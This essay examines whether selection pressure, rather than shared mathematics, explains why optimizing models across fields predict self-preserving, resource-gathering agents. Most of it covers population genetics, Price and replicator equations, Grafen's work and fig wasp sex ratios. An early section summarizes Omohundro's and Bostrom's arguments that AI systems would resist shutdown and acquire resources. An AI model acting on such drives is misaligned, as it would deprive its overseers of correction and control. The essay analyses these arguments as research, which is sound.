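# Selection pressure as a common cause behind optimizing models

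## Two explanations of why optimizing models agree across fields

An optimizing model predicts behaviour by finding what would maximize some quantity under stated constraints. In biologists' models of organisms, the quantity is the number of surviving offspring or a stand-in such as energy gained per hour of foraging. In economists' models of firms, it is usually profit. Many scholars of international politics model states in much the same way, with security or power as the quantity. None of them needs to believe that a bee calculates the optimum or that a government has a single mind, because an optimizing model is approximately true if its predictions are close to observed behaviour.

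Besides a method, the models in all three fields share a result: the agent protects its own survival and gathers resources. The animal avoids predators and stores fat, the firm stays solvent and builds up capital, and the state arms itself and looks for territory or allies. Animals, companies and governments have little else in common, so the agreement needs explaining. It also bears on artificial intelligence, because several writers have reached the same conclusion about advanced AI systems.

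### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) began *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, it will resist being turned off and will acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. A robot that is off wins no games, so a robot that chooses actions by their effect on games won will rate shutdown very low. Extra time, energy and matter help with chess, as with nearly everything. Neither tendency requires malice or a built-in wish to live. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

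In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the point. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, because those means raise the chance of reaching almost any goal. These means include survival, resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking and better technology. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi has a reason to keep itself running and to turn matter into computers.

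Bostrom attached conditions to this. The agent's goal has to reach some way into the future. An agent that can't acquire resources easily may find that more of them aren't worth the effort. And where other agents have similar powers, strategic considerations complicate the reasoning in ways that, he wrote, "we do not currently fully comprehend". His clearest case is a superintelligence without rivals. Organisms, firms and states nearly always have rivals, so it is awkward to use them to support his argument.

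Both arguments describe an agent that works out what would serve its goal and then does it, so neither depends on selection. Bostrom notes that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it evolved, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake. If organisms, firms and states protect themselves because of selection, that lesson applies to machines only if something relevantly like selection acts on them too. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the argument that natural selection will shape AI, takes roughly this position and accepts that there would be a grave danger if AI systems came to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

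Still, when models in biology, economics and international politics agree, the agreement looks like evidence. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called it consilience when a hypothesis framed for one class of facts also explains, without adjustment, facts of a different kind. According to Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, Whewell argued that rules from "remote and unconnected quarters" can lead to the same point only because the truth lies there. Later writers use the word more loosely, for any support a claim gains from independent kinds of evidence, and *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* stresses how far that is from Whewell's own notion. In both senses, the strength of the support depends on the sources being unconnected.

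John Stuart Mill doubted that the argument was as strong as Whewell thought. He gave the example of someone who has deciphered most of an inscription and then correctly guesses the remaining letters. The correct guess adds little support for the reading, because a wrong reading that fits the visible letters will often fit the others too, for instance if the carver deliberately gave the text a double meaning. Similarly, if three fields start from the same mathematics, their conclusions will match even if the mathematics describes none of them well.

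### A modelling artefact or a shared cause

A modelling artefact is agreement between fields that comes from their using the same mathematical assumptions. It is easy to see how one could arise here. Let $U$ be any quantity at all, and suppose that more resources widen an agent's options from a set $A$ to a larger set $B$ that contains $A$. Then

$$\max_{B} U \;\geq\; \max_{A} U,$$

since every option in $A$ is still available in $B$. More resources never lower the best attainable result, whatever $U$ measures. Survival works in a similar way. If $U$ adds up payoffs over future periods, and an agent that no longer exists collects nothing, a maximizer will pay something to stay in existence as long as those periods are worth having. No fact about animals or companies has entered the argument. Anyone who writes down a maximizer with a future and a budget will get an agent that tends to protect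 itself and gather resources.

Models of artificial agents share this origin. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that economics and AI research both start from expected utility maximization, the assumption that an agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted payoff. Omohundro took his model of a rational machine directly from the foundations of microeconomics, so its resemblance to the economist's firm does not count as an independent discovery.

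The rival explanation is that the agreement has a cause in the world. Natural selection, market competition (in an argument that Milton Friedman made famous) and war each remove or outcompete the units that behave badly by the relevant standard. Those that remain behave roughly as if they maximized something. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave a short version of the argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. An adversary who spots such a pattern can make money from it, so in a market other agents push each agent towards consistency. Competing species likewise exploit one another's mistakes, and natural selection tends to remove those mistakes. Omohundro made the argument for economics and biology but did not extend it to states.

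The two explanations are compatible. Shared mathematics could explain why the models agree, while selection explains why one of them fits. Selection could also be strong in one field and weak in another, which is a reason to examine each field separately.

The two explanations do differ in what we should expect to observe. Omohundro argues in his talk that economics and evolution "can only put pressures on behaviors which competitors are currently exploiting". If selection makes an optimizing model fit, the fit should be closer where selection is stronger. Behaviour that affects many offspring in every generation should lie near the predicted optimum, while behaviour that is rarely needed, or where mistakes do little harm, can lie far from it. The strength-of-selection test checks for this pattern, which the artefact explanation gives no reason to expect because the algebra is the same in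 a fiercely competitive market and in a protected monopoly.

Bostrom notes that a clever enough bookmaker can be certain to take money from a person whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but those beliefs do little harm if the person never meets one or never bets. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to go further than evolution or markets, since they could look for weaknesses that nobody exploits yet. That would be foresight, which would need separate evidence.

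One weakness of the test is that situations that recur often also give agents practice, so a manager or a general may do well in them through learning, without selection. The reasoning also becomes circular if an investigator infers strong selection from a good fit and then uses strong selection to explain that fit. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, a working paper on models of persistence, makes the same objection to calling whatever survived "fit" after the event. The strength of selection must be measured independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, for example by how often a situation arises or how damaging a mistake is.

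### What makes a process a selection process

In a selection process, variants differ in success because of their traits, and the successful ones are retained or copied. Definitions usually start from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), which reduces Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that the population will change while these conditions hold.

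He pointed out that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would do as well as genes. They do not even require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, selection is occurring. He also described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules, which an enzyme copied in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary molecules grows more than a thousandfold in forty minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so neither was favored. The molecules were the same in both tubes, so the strength of selection on a trait depends on the surroundings.

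The conditions for selection are general enough to apply to molecules, populations, species or whole communities, so biologists had theorized freely about selection at all these levels. Lewontin found almost no direct evidence for much of this theorizing. It is just as easy to describe firms or states as varying, competing and passing on their habits without looking for evidence of selection.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, looked at cases where such summaries fail. One correction is that the trait must be heritable, but fitness need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families, average height rises even if everyone is equally fertile in the next. The conditions can also hold without any change, as in a case he took from Robert Brandon. Suppose that wealth brings more offspring and richer parents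 have richer children, but children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. This decline can exactly cancel the advantage of the rich, leaving the distribution of wealth unchanged.

A third case, which Godfrey-Smith calls culling, matters for firms and states. It occurs when, for example, some individuals die of a disease, others resist it, and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he was inclined to see this as only a fragment of natural selection. Bankruptcy and conquest look more like culling than breeding. Culling is a selection process in the sense given above, because retention is enough, but it can't produce anything better than the best variant already present. Gradual improvement requires copies and new variation among them.

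### The Price and replicator equations

The biologist George Price published an equation in 1970 that keeps the accounts of such a process. Let $z$ be the value of a trait, and let $w$ be fitness, the expected contribution of a variant to the next round, which in a simple case is its number of offspring. A bar marks an average. In the form that appears in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014),

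$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The left side is the change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness. The covariance on the right is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term accounts for imperfect copying. It averages $\Delta z$, the difference in the trait between offspring and their parent, and gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

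In a population of 100, fifty individuals have trait value 0 and leave one offspring each, and the other fifty have trait value 1 and leave two each. Average fitness is 1.5 and the average trait value is 0.5. The average of $wz$ is 1, so the covariance is $1 - 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If copying is perfect, the last term is zero and the average trait value rises by $0.25 / 1.5$, or about 0.167, to 0.667. A direct count gives the same average, since 100 of the 150 offspring have trait value 1.

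If copying is imperfect and a quarter of the offspring of trait-1 parents revert to 0, the last term becomes $0.5 \times 2 \times (-0.25) = -0.25$, which cancels the covariance. There are then 75 offspring with each trait, and the average trait stays at 0.5 although selection is as strong as before.

The replicator equation follows the shares of the variants over time, on the assumption that copying is perfect. If variant $i$ has share $x_i$ and fitness $w_i$, its share changes in each round by

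$$\Delta x_i = x_i\,\frac{w_i - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}.$$

A variant that does better than average spreads in proportion to the share it already has. In the example with perfect copying, the share of trait 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.667, then to 0.8 and 0.889, and approaches 1.

Writing a process in the form of the Price equation does not show that the process optimizes, because the equation is an identity. One derives it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, and Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes its forms as "simply notational descriptions for change". People have even applied it to the selection of music loops. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses the complaint that the equation is a tautology and can fool people into thinking they have built a model of their system. *Inhomogeneous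 maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains that the equation gives only the immediate response, and that predicting further ahead requires more assumptions.

A variation on the example shows that two populations can have the same numbers in the Price equation for one generation and still evolve differently afterwards. Trait 0 still has fitness 1, but the fitness of trait 1 now falls as the trait becomes common, according to $4 - 4x$, where $x$ is its share. This is frequency dependence, which means that a variant's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. At the start $x$ is 0.5, so trait 1 has fitness 2, every number in the Price equation is the same as before, and the average trait again rises to 0.667. With fixed fitness, trait 1 then takes over and average fitness climbs from 1.5 towards 2. With frequency dependence, trait 1 settles at a share of 0.75, where both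 variants have fitness 1, so selection has lowered average fitness from 1.5 to 1.

The same caution applies to comparisons between fields. Frank shows that natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, can all be written in one mathematical form. This helps researchers move techniques from one field to another, but it does not show that these processes favour the same things, let alone that they favour survival. Farzulla, whose own framework centres on a replicator equation, warns that similarity across domains can suggest a model, but the model needs to be tested separately in each new domain.

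### Questions for each case

What decides between a shared cause and a modelling artefact is the detail of each process, and five questions bring it out.

- What varies? It could be genes, business routines, military policies or the parameters of a network.
- What is there in the process that copies or retains the successful variants, and how faithfully does it do so?
- What counts as success? Staying in existence is one kind, and a high rating from an outside measure is another.
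- Is that success the same quantity that the optimizing model maximizes? A market that removes insolvent firms need not reward the largest profit.
- Is selection strong and frequent enough, against chance, copying errors and a changing environment, to bring behaviour near the predicted optimum?

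## What population genetics proves about fitness maximization

Biologists know the rules of genetic inheritance far more exactly than anyone knows how firms pass on routines or states pass on policies. So if any selection process can be proved to produce maximizers, it should be natural selection. Biologists disagree about whether it does. Ecologists who study animal behaviour usually assume so, and Davies, Krebs and West write in their textbook that individuals "should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness". Population geneticists, who calculate how gene frequencies change between generations, mostly doubt that their equations support this. One of them, A. W. F. Edwards, called the hill-climbing metaphor "too crude" for the complexities of inheritance.

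The philosopher Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, pointed out that "maximization" covers four claims. Each claim is about either the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual, and about either the equilibrium of evolution or the direction in which it moves.

| | Where evolution comes to rest | Which way evolution moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness |
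| Fitness of individuals | A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the fittest feasible phenotype | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

A phenotype is the set of an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour. Sewall Wright's 1932 picture of evolution as a climb towards "adaptive peaks" belongs to the top row. Ecologists' optimizing models need the bottom row because they predict what an individual animal will do.

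### One locus

The case for rising mean fitness is simplest when offspring are exact copies of their parents and each variant's fitness is constant. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the copying term vanishes and the covariance becomes a variance:

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The variance in fitness is never negative, so mean fitness rises until all members of the population are equally fit. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result and notes that the rise ends at the fitness of the best variant in the original population.

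Sexual reproduction does not make exact copies. Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass one of them, at random, to each offspring. Suppose that one locus (a gene's position on the chromosome) has two alleles, or versions, called A and S, with frequencies $p$ and $q = 1 - p$. If mating is random, the three genotypes AA, AS and SS occur in the proportions $p^2$, $2pq$ and $q^2$, and mean fitness is

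$$\bar{w} = p^2 w_{AA} + 2pq\,w_{AS} + q^2 w_{SS}.$$

The change in the frequency of A over one generation then works out as

$$\Delta p = \frac{pq}{2\bar{w}}\,\frac{d\bar{w}}{dp}.$$

The derivative is the slope of mean fitness as A becomes more common. A spreads if more of it would raise mean fitness and declines if more of it would lower mean fitness, so mean fitness rises in both cases. Birch cites two proofs from 1959 that, under these assumptions, mean fitness reliably rises and the stable equilibria are maxima. The assumptions include that fitness does not depend on how common the genotypes are and that selection acts only through survival.

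*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) connects the result to a symmetry. An AS individual has the same fitness whichever parent supplied the S, so pairing with S affects A's success exactly as pairing with A affects S's. In replicator models, mean fitness is certain to rise only if the table of such effects is symmetric. Without that symmetry, a population can follow a closed cycle, and *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) shows that mean fitness may then rise and fall repeatedly while its time average stays constant.

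Even where mean fitness reaches its maximum, most individuals may be far from theirs. Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. People with two copies of the sickle allele S have the disease, while people with one copy do not have it and resist malaria better than people with none. Illustrative fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. An A allele is paired with another A with probability $p$ and with an S with probability $q$, so its average fitness is $0.9p + q$. The average fitness of S is $p + 0.2q$. Frequencies stop changing when the two are equal. This requires $0.8q = 0.1p$, so the sickle allele settles at a frequency of one ninth, or about 11%. The equilibrium is stable because S does better than A when it is rarer than this and worse when it is more common.

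At this equilibrium, about 79% of newborns are AA, 20% are AS and 1% are SS. Mean fitness is 0.911, the highest that any allele frequency allows under random mating. But roughly 80% of individuals lack the fittest genotype, AS, and selection will not change this, because AS parents also have AA and SS children. So the claim about the mean holds in this model, but the individual claim about equilibrium fails, at least on the ordinary meaning of "stable".

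### Two loci

With a second locus, mean fitness is no longer guaranteed to increase. According to *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973), P. A. P. Moran proved in 1964 that mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, that a population's equilibria do not generally match the stationary points of mean fitness, and that mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

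A simpler model than Moran's shows the mechanism. Suppose each individual has one copy of each of two genes, both genes come in versions K and L, and the versions work well only if they match. KK and LL have fitness 1, while KL and LK have fitness 0.5. A population that is half KK and half LL has a mean fitness of 1. If it mates at random, half of the matings are between the two types, and half of the offspring from those matings are mismatched, so a quarter of the next generation is mismatched and mean fitness drops to 0.875. It then falls to 0.839 and approaches 0.82, where selection removes mismatched individuals as fast as mating produces them. Throughout, K and L each have a frequency of one half at both genes.

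The equilibrium in this example is unstable, since a small excess of K at both loci would move the population to all KK. But Birch notes that once a model goes beyond constant fitnesses at one locus, equilibria that are not maxima can also be stable. The underlying problem is epistasis, meaning that a gene's effect depends on which other genes accompany it. A gene that helped a parent may therefore harm offspring that inherit it in a different combination.

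Adaptation can continue even when mean fitness falls. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied symmetric models in which selection favours an intermediate value of a trait. The average trait moved steadily towards the optimum, although mean fitness did not change steadily in one direction. In these models, an ecologist would have predicted the average trait correctly, even though population geneticists are right that selection does not always increase mean fitness.

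### Frequency dependence

The genetic models so far leave out frequency dependence, which is common in real populations. A tree that grows tall gains light only while its neighbours are shorter, and an aggressive animal does well among timid ones but may do badly among other aggressive ones. In such cases an allele spreads if its carriers currently leave more offspring than their rivals, even if its spread makes life worse for everyone.

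*Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) gives a model in which selection lowers a population's average fecundity. Suppose, for example, that a mutation raises its bearer's fecundity by 10% of the baseline and lowers an unrelated neighbour's by 30%. Mutants and non-mutants are equally likely to have mutant neighbours, so the harm falls on both equally and the mutants keep their advantage. Once everyone carries the mutation, average fecundity is 80% of the baseline. Selection of this kind can even drive a population extinct.

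Frequency dependence can also cause a population to settle at a minimum of fitness. If competition is fiercest among similar individuals, a population may evolve towards a common food source and end up so crowded there that any slightly different individual would do better. The population may then split into diverging groups. Birch, summarizing more than fifty years of work, concludes that with frequency dependence mean fitness does not reliably increase and is rarely at a maximum at equilibrium.

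The claim about individuals is easier to defend. In the fecundity example, no mutant could gain by losing the mutation alone, although everybody would gain if all of them lost it. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each individual's behaviour is the best response to what the others are doing. An optimizing model can therefore predict individuals well even when the population as a whole does badly. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) also mention the reverse case, games in which mean fitness is at its maximum although one kind of player would be better off in another equilibrium.

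Selection need not lead to a Nash equilibrium. If three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each can spread at the expense of the type it beats until the type that beats it becomes common. Selection favours the currently fitter type at every step, but these steps need not produce any overall improvement.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, seems to contradict much of this. It equates the rate of increase in a population's fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. Fisher later constructed an example in which mean fitness falls, although many readers took the theorem to mean that it never does. George Price proposed in 1972 that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness, and on that reading it is exactly true.

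Which part depends on what Fisher called an average effect. Roughly, the average effect of an allele is the change in fitness to expect from giving a randomly chosen individual one more copy of it. The additive genetic variance $\sigma_A^2$ is the part of the variance in fitness that these average effects account for. In a one-locus model with separate generations, the theorem is

$$\Delta_F\bar{w} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{w}},$$

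where $\Delta_F\bar{w}$ is the change in mean fitness that would follow from the new allele frequencies if every average effect kept its old value.

In the earlier example, one variant has fitness 1 and the other has fitness $4 - 4x$, where $x$ is the second variant's share of the population. At $x = 0.5$ the fitnesses are 1 and 2, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The partial change in mean fitness is $0.25/1.5$, or about +0.167. But in the next generation $x$ is 0.667 and the second variant's fitness has dropped to 1.333, so mean fitness is 1.222 and the total change is −0.278. The theorem is correct, but it leaves out a loss of 0.444 caused by the spread of the successful variant.

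For the same reason, Birch denies that the theorem isolates the effect of selection. Selection changes gene frequencies, and those changes alter the average effects, so the omitted part is partly caused by selection. Samir Okasha had suggested reading the partial change as the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that the "environment" must then include the genotype frequencies, which selection necessarily changes in the problematic cases. Warren Ewens more modestly reads the partial change as the part one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom, and Birch thinks this reading has real content.

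Lehmann and Rousset give an even simpler example. If population size is constant and each individual has one parent, the average number of surviving offspring per individual is always one, so mean fitness in that sense cannot rise, however much variance there is. The partial change is positive, but worsening competition cancels it exactly.

Recent papers have not settled the matter. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) keeps the division into a part with average effects held constant and a remainder, and describes the first part as the change in gene frequencies that natural selection causes. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) starts from the premise that the theorem is not universal and looks for another quantity that never decreases. It also notes that Fisher did not explicitly account for genetic drift, the random change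 in gene frequencies that affects every finite population. According to *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* (2024), under some conditions on birth and death rates, chance shifts mean fitness in a finite population in a particular direction even when there is no variation in fitness.

### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

The biologist Alan Grafen tried to justify the ecologists' practice directly, with an argument about individuals. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, he described his Formal Darwinism project as a bridge between biologists who assume something close to fitness optimization and biologists who think that no useful sense of fitness is at an optimum. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, he attributed the geneticists' view that selection maximizes nothing to a misunderstanding of what fitness maximization means.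 He could reasonably say that examples in which the population mean declines do not refute a claim about individuals.

Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, put the Price equation on one side of the bridge. On the other he put an optimization program, which consists of a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to be made as large as possible. Two definitions connect them. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some possible heritable quantity would change in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some feasible phenotype were it present. With an individual's expected relative number of offspring as the quantity, Grafen proved four links:

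1. If every individual is optimal, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
2. If all individuals are suboptimal to the same degree, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection.
3. If individuals differ in success, there is scope for selection, and each gene frequency changes by its covariance with success.
4. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every individual is optimal.

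The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that a parent is equally likely to pass on either of its two gene copies, and that all individuals face the same problem. The 2002 version also excluded social interaction and frequency dependence. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour by changing the quantity to inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. Lehmann and Rousset object that this extension works only if the effects of different individuals' behaviour simply add up. Without that assumption one can still construct a function for individuals to maximize, but it no longer corresponds to fecundity or fitness and often has no clear biological meaning.

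Birch accepts the proofs but disputes what follows from them. An ecologist wants to know whether optimal behaviour goes with a stable equilibrium, and the links are not about stable equilibria. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, allele frequencies do not change, yet there is scope for selection in Grafen's sense, because a conceivable gene that gave resistance without anaemia would spread. Conversely, in a population made up entirely of AS individuals, all are optimal, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But a quarter of their children will be AA and a quarter SS, so with the fitnesses used above, mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.775 in one generation. The links about change have a similar gap, because they hold both for a population that cycles and for one that steadily improves.

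Okasha and Paternotte argue that Grafen's links would hold even in a world where genetic constraints were everywhere and hardly any organism was optimal, so the links give no reason to think that the real world is different. They also question Grafen's basis for describing cases such as sickle-cell anaemia as exceptional, since interactions between genes are common. The success of ecologists' models might show that the troublesome interactions are rare, but then the reason to expect organisms to be optimal would be that success, not the links. Okasha and Paternotte think the links could still be useful as axioms that any acceptable definition of fitness must satisfy.

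In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar also finds it implausible that frequency-dependent selection maximizes any quantity closely related to fitness. He questions whether selection on inclusive fitness still counts as individual selection, from which the project aimed to derive good design.

Grafen had discussed the awkward genetic cases and conceded that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". He nevertheless maintained that we should very generally expect something close to fitness maximization unless particular kinds of circumstances intervene. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), a reply to his commentators, he admitted some overselling, rejected every charge of substantive technical error and welcomed the idea of treating the links as axioms. He left open whether an optimization program is the right way to represent design. None of this answers the objection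 that the links do not show how often organisms end up optimal. Birch points out that Grafen had written in 2008 that the links do not directly establish when to expect optimality, and that doing so would require further assumptions about dynamics.

By 2020 the debate had shifted to whether any single quantity fits all social behaviour. Paternotte's *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (2020) concludes from the rival results of Grafen and of Lehmann and Rousset that nothing guarantees that individuals generally act as if they maximized something.

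### The streetcar theory

The best theoretical case for individual maximization applies only to the long run. Hammerstein (1996), in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Details of the genetic system determine the temporary stops, and the population moves on when a mutation overcomes the genetic constraint holding it there. It can stop permanently only where no mutation that is likely to arise could invade. Hammerstein showed that such a state is a fitness maximum or, where fitness depends on what others do, a Nash equilibrium.

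On this view, the sickle-cell equilibrium is temporary. Suppose a new allele appeared whose carriers all had a fitness of 1, whatever their other allele. Since mean fitness is 0.911, the new allele would at first become nearly 10% more common each generation, and it would eventually replace both A and S. Every individual would then have the best available phenotype. Mutation, which Grafen's proofs exclude, makes this possible. *Game Theory and Population Dynamics in Complex Genetical Systems* draws the same distinction between a short-term process that reshuffles existing genotypes and a long-term one in which new genes replace old ones.

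The theory does not show that populations reach the final stop. Suitable mutations have to occur, and the genetic basis of the trait has to be flexible enough for them to remove the obstacle. The selective environment must also stay the same while the population moves slowly from one stop to the next, so optimal behaviour is less likely in a newly colonized habitat, for example. Some systems have no final stop, and even where one exists, a series of gene substitutions may not lead to it. No theorem can establish whether a given trait has met these conditions, because that depends on the trait's history.

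Birch suggests giving up the search for a universal principle of fitness maximization and looking for conditional ones, which would specify the mating system, mutation rate and pattern of social interaction under which selection reliably produces organisms that solve a particular optimization problem. Some traits do come close to the best feasible option, and Birch infers that the special conditions maximization requires probably held while those traits evolved. Biologists can try to find out whether they did. Sceptics usually reason in the other direction, arguing that maximization must be rare because natural populations rarely meet those conditions.

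Birch avoids circularity by treating the conditions as hypotheses about ancestral mating and inheritance that must be tested separately. For the common-cause explanation, this means that even natural selection does not justify treating organisms as maximizers in general. The support has to come from particular traits, such as the sex ratios of fig wasps.

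## Fig wasp sex ratios as a test of selection

The wasps that pollinate fig trees give biologists an unusually direct test of whether selection makes an optimizing model fit. The model predicts the share of sons among a mother's offspring from the number of mothers that lay eggs in the same fig, which researchers can count. Some numbers of mothers are common in a species and others are rare, so researchers can check whether the wasps come closer to the predicted optimum in the situations that selection has acted on most often.

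### Life inside a fig

Tiny flowers line the hollow inside of a fig. A female wasp, already mated and carrying pollen, squeezes in through a narrow opening, often losing her wings on the way. She pollinates flowers, lays one egg in each of as many flowers as she can, and in many species dies there. Her sons emerge first. They chew into the flowers that hold young females, mate with the females, and then cut a tunnel through the wall of the fig. The females leave through the tunnel to find other figs, while in most species the males mate only in the fig where they hatched. A mother can control the sex of each egg, because fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons.

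In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why this way of life favours daughters. A lone mother's sons compete only with one another to mate with their sisters. Once she has enough sons to mate with all her daughters and open the fig, another son adds no grandchildren, but another daughter would. When many mothers share a fig, most of a son's rivals come from other families, so extra sons can win matings from other mothers' sons. The best share of sons therefore rises with the number of mothers. Biologists call this local mate competition.

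A fig wasp mother will probably never leave the fig she enters, so her fitness depends on how many of her descendants leave it and hardly at all on her own survival. The case can therefore show whether selection produces optimal behaviour, but it doesn't support the idea that optimal behaviour must include self-preservation.

### The predicted share of sons

Suppose that $n$ mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a fig and that their offspring mate at random. One mother lays a share $r$ of sons, and each of the others lays a share $\hat{r}$. Ignoring inbreeding for the moment, her success per egg is the daughters she produces plus the females that her sons mate with:

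$$W = (1-r) + \frac{r}{r+(n-1)\hat{r}}\,\bigl[(1-r)+(n-1)(1-\hat{r})\bigr].$$

The fraction is her sons' share of all the males in the fig, and the term in square brackets is the total number of females. The predicted share of sons in a brood is the Nash equilibrium, where no mother gains by changing only her own share. It equals $(n-1)/(2n)$, which is one quarter for two mothers, one third for three, and close to one half for many.

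For example, suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each in the same fig. If both lay 50 sons, each has 50 daughters and her sons mate with 50 females, for a total of 100 daughters and mates. If one of them switches to 25 sons, she has 75 daughters. Her sons are now a third of the males and mate with a third of the 125 females, or about 42, so her total rises to 117. The other mother's total rises to 133, because her sons now get two thirds of the matings. The mother who switched still does better than mothers in figs where everyone lays half sons, who get only 100.

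Inbreeding pushes the optimum further towards daughters. When brothers mate with sisters, the daughters in the next generation are more closely related to their mothers, while the relatedness of sons does not change. With $F$ as a measure of inbreeding, from 0 for none to 1 for complete inbreeding, the predicted share is

$$r^* = \frac{n-1}{2n}\times\frac{1+F}{1+2F}.$$

For two mothers and $F = 0.2$, this is $\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1.2}{1.4} = \tfrac{3}{14}$, or about 21% sons. One would expect $F = 0.2$ in a species that typically has two mothers per fig.

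The formula fails for a lone mother because it predicts no sons, which would leave her daughters unmated and sealed in the fig. Hamilton noticed this and said that she should lay just enough sons to mate with her daughters and let them out. That number depends on how many females a male can mate with and how hard the fig is to open. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) conclude in their review, *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, that no current model gives a testable number for lone mothers. Across 39 species, lone mothers average 12% sons.

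### Common and rare situations

The general direction of the prediction holds up well. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical shares of about 10% sons for one mother, 25% for two and 40% for four. Greeff and Kjellberg compared figs with one and two mothers in 33 data sets, and the share of sons was lower with two mothers than with one in only two.

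Many theories could correctly predict the direction of a change in sex ratio, so comparing common situations with rare ones is more informative. Herre (1987), in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios*, studied 13 species and reported qualitative agreement with the theory in broods of one or two mothers. According to Greeff and Newman (2010), in *Testing Models of Facultative Sex Ratio Adjustment in the Pollinating Fig Wasp*, the study also showed that the fit is closer in situations the wasps encounter more often.

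Herre, Machado and West (2001), in *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios*, extended the comparison to natural populations of 15 species. They admitted that average sex ratios sometimes missed the optimum, that individual mothers differed in the same situation, and that some of the models' inputs were doubtful. They were therefore unsure whether they were testing the wasps' behavior or the theory itself. To partly resolve this, they estimated how often each species encountered each situation. Across species, deviations from the predicted optimum were fewest in the most common situations, and individual mothers also varied least there.

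The second result is the more robust of the two, because one can measure how much mothers differ without knowing the optimum. It also follows from a general expectation in *Stabilizing Selection and Variance in Fig Wasp Sex-Ratios* (West and Herre, 1998) that where selection holds a trait near an intermediate value, the trait should vary less the more it matters for fitness. The averages need more careful interpretation because rare situations supply fewer broods, so chance alone can push an average further from the prediction.

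Selection can produce this pattern because it acts on a response to a situation only when that situation arises. A modelling artefact would not produce it, because Hamilton's formula uses the same algebra for a fig with two mothers as for one with seven and has no term for how often a wasp's ancestors encountered either.

The wasp evidence also avoids two weaknesses of the strength-of-selection test. Practice can't explain the fit, because a wasp that lays all her eggs in one fig has no chance to practice. The reasoning also isn't circular, because researchers can estimate how often a situation arises by counting dead mothers inside figs, without looking at the sex of the offspring. The count can miss some mothers, because in some species they leave the fig after laying.

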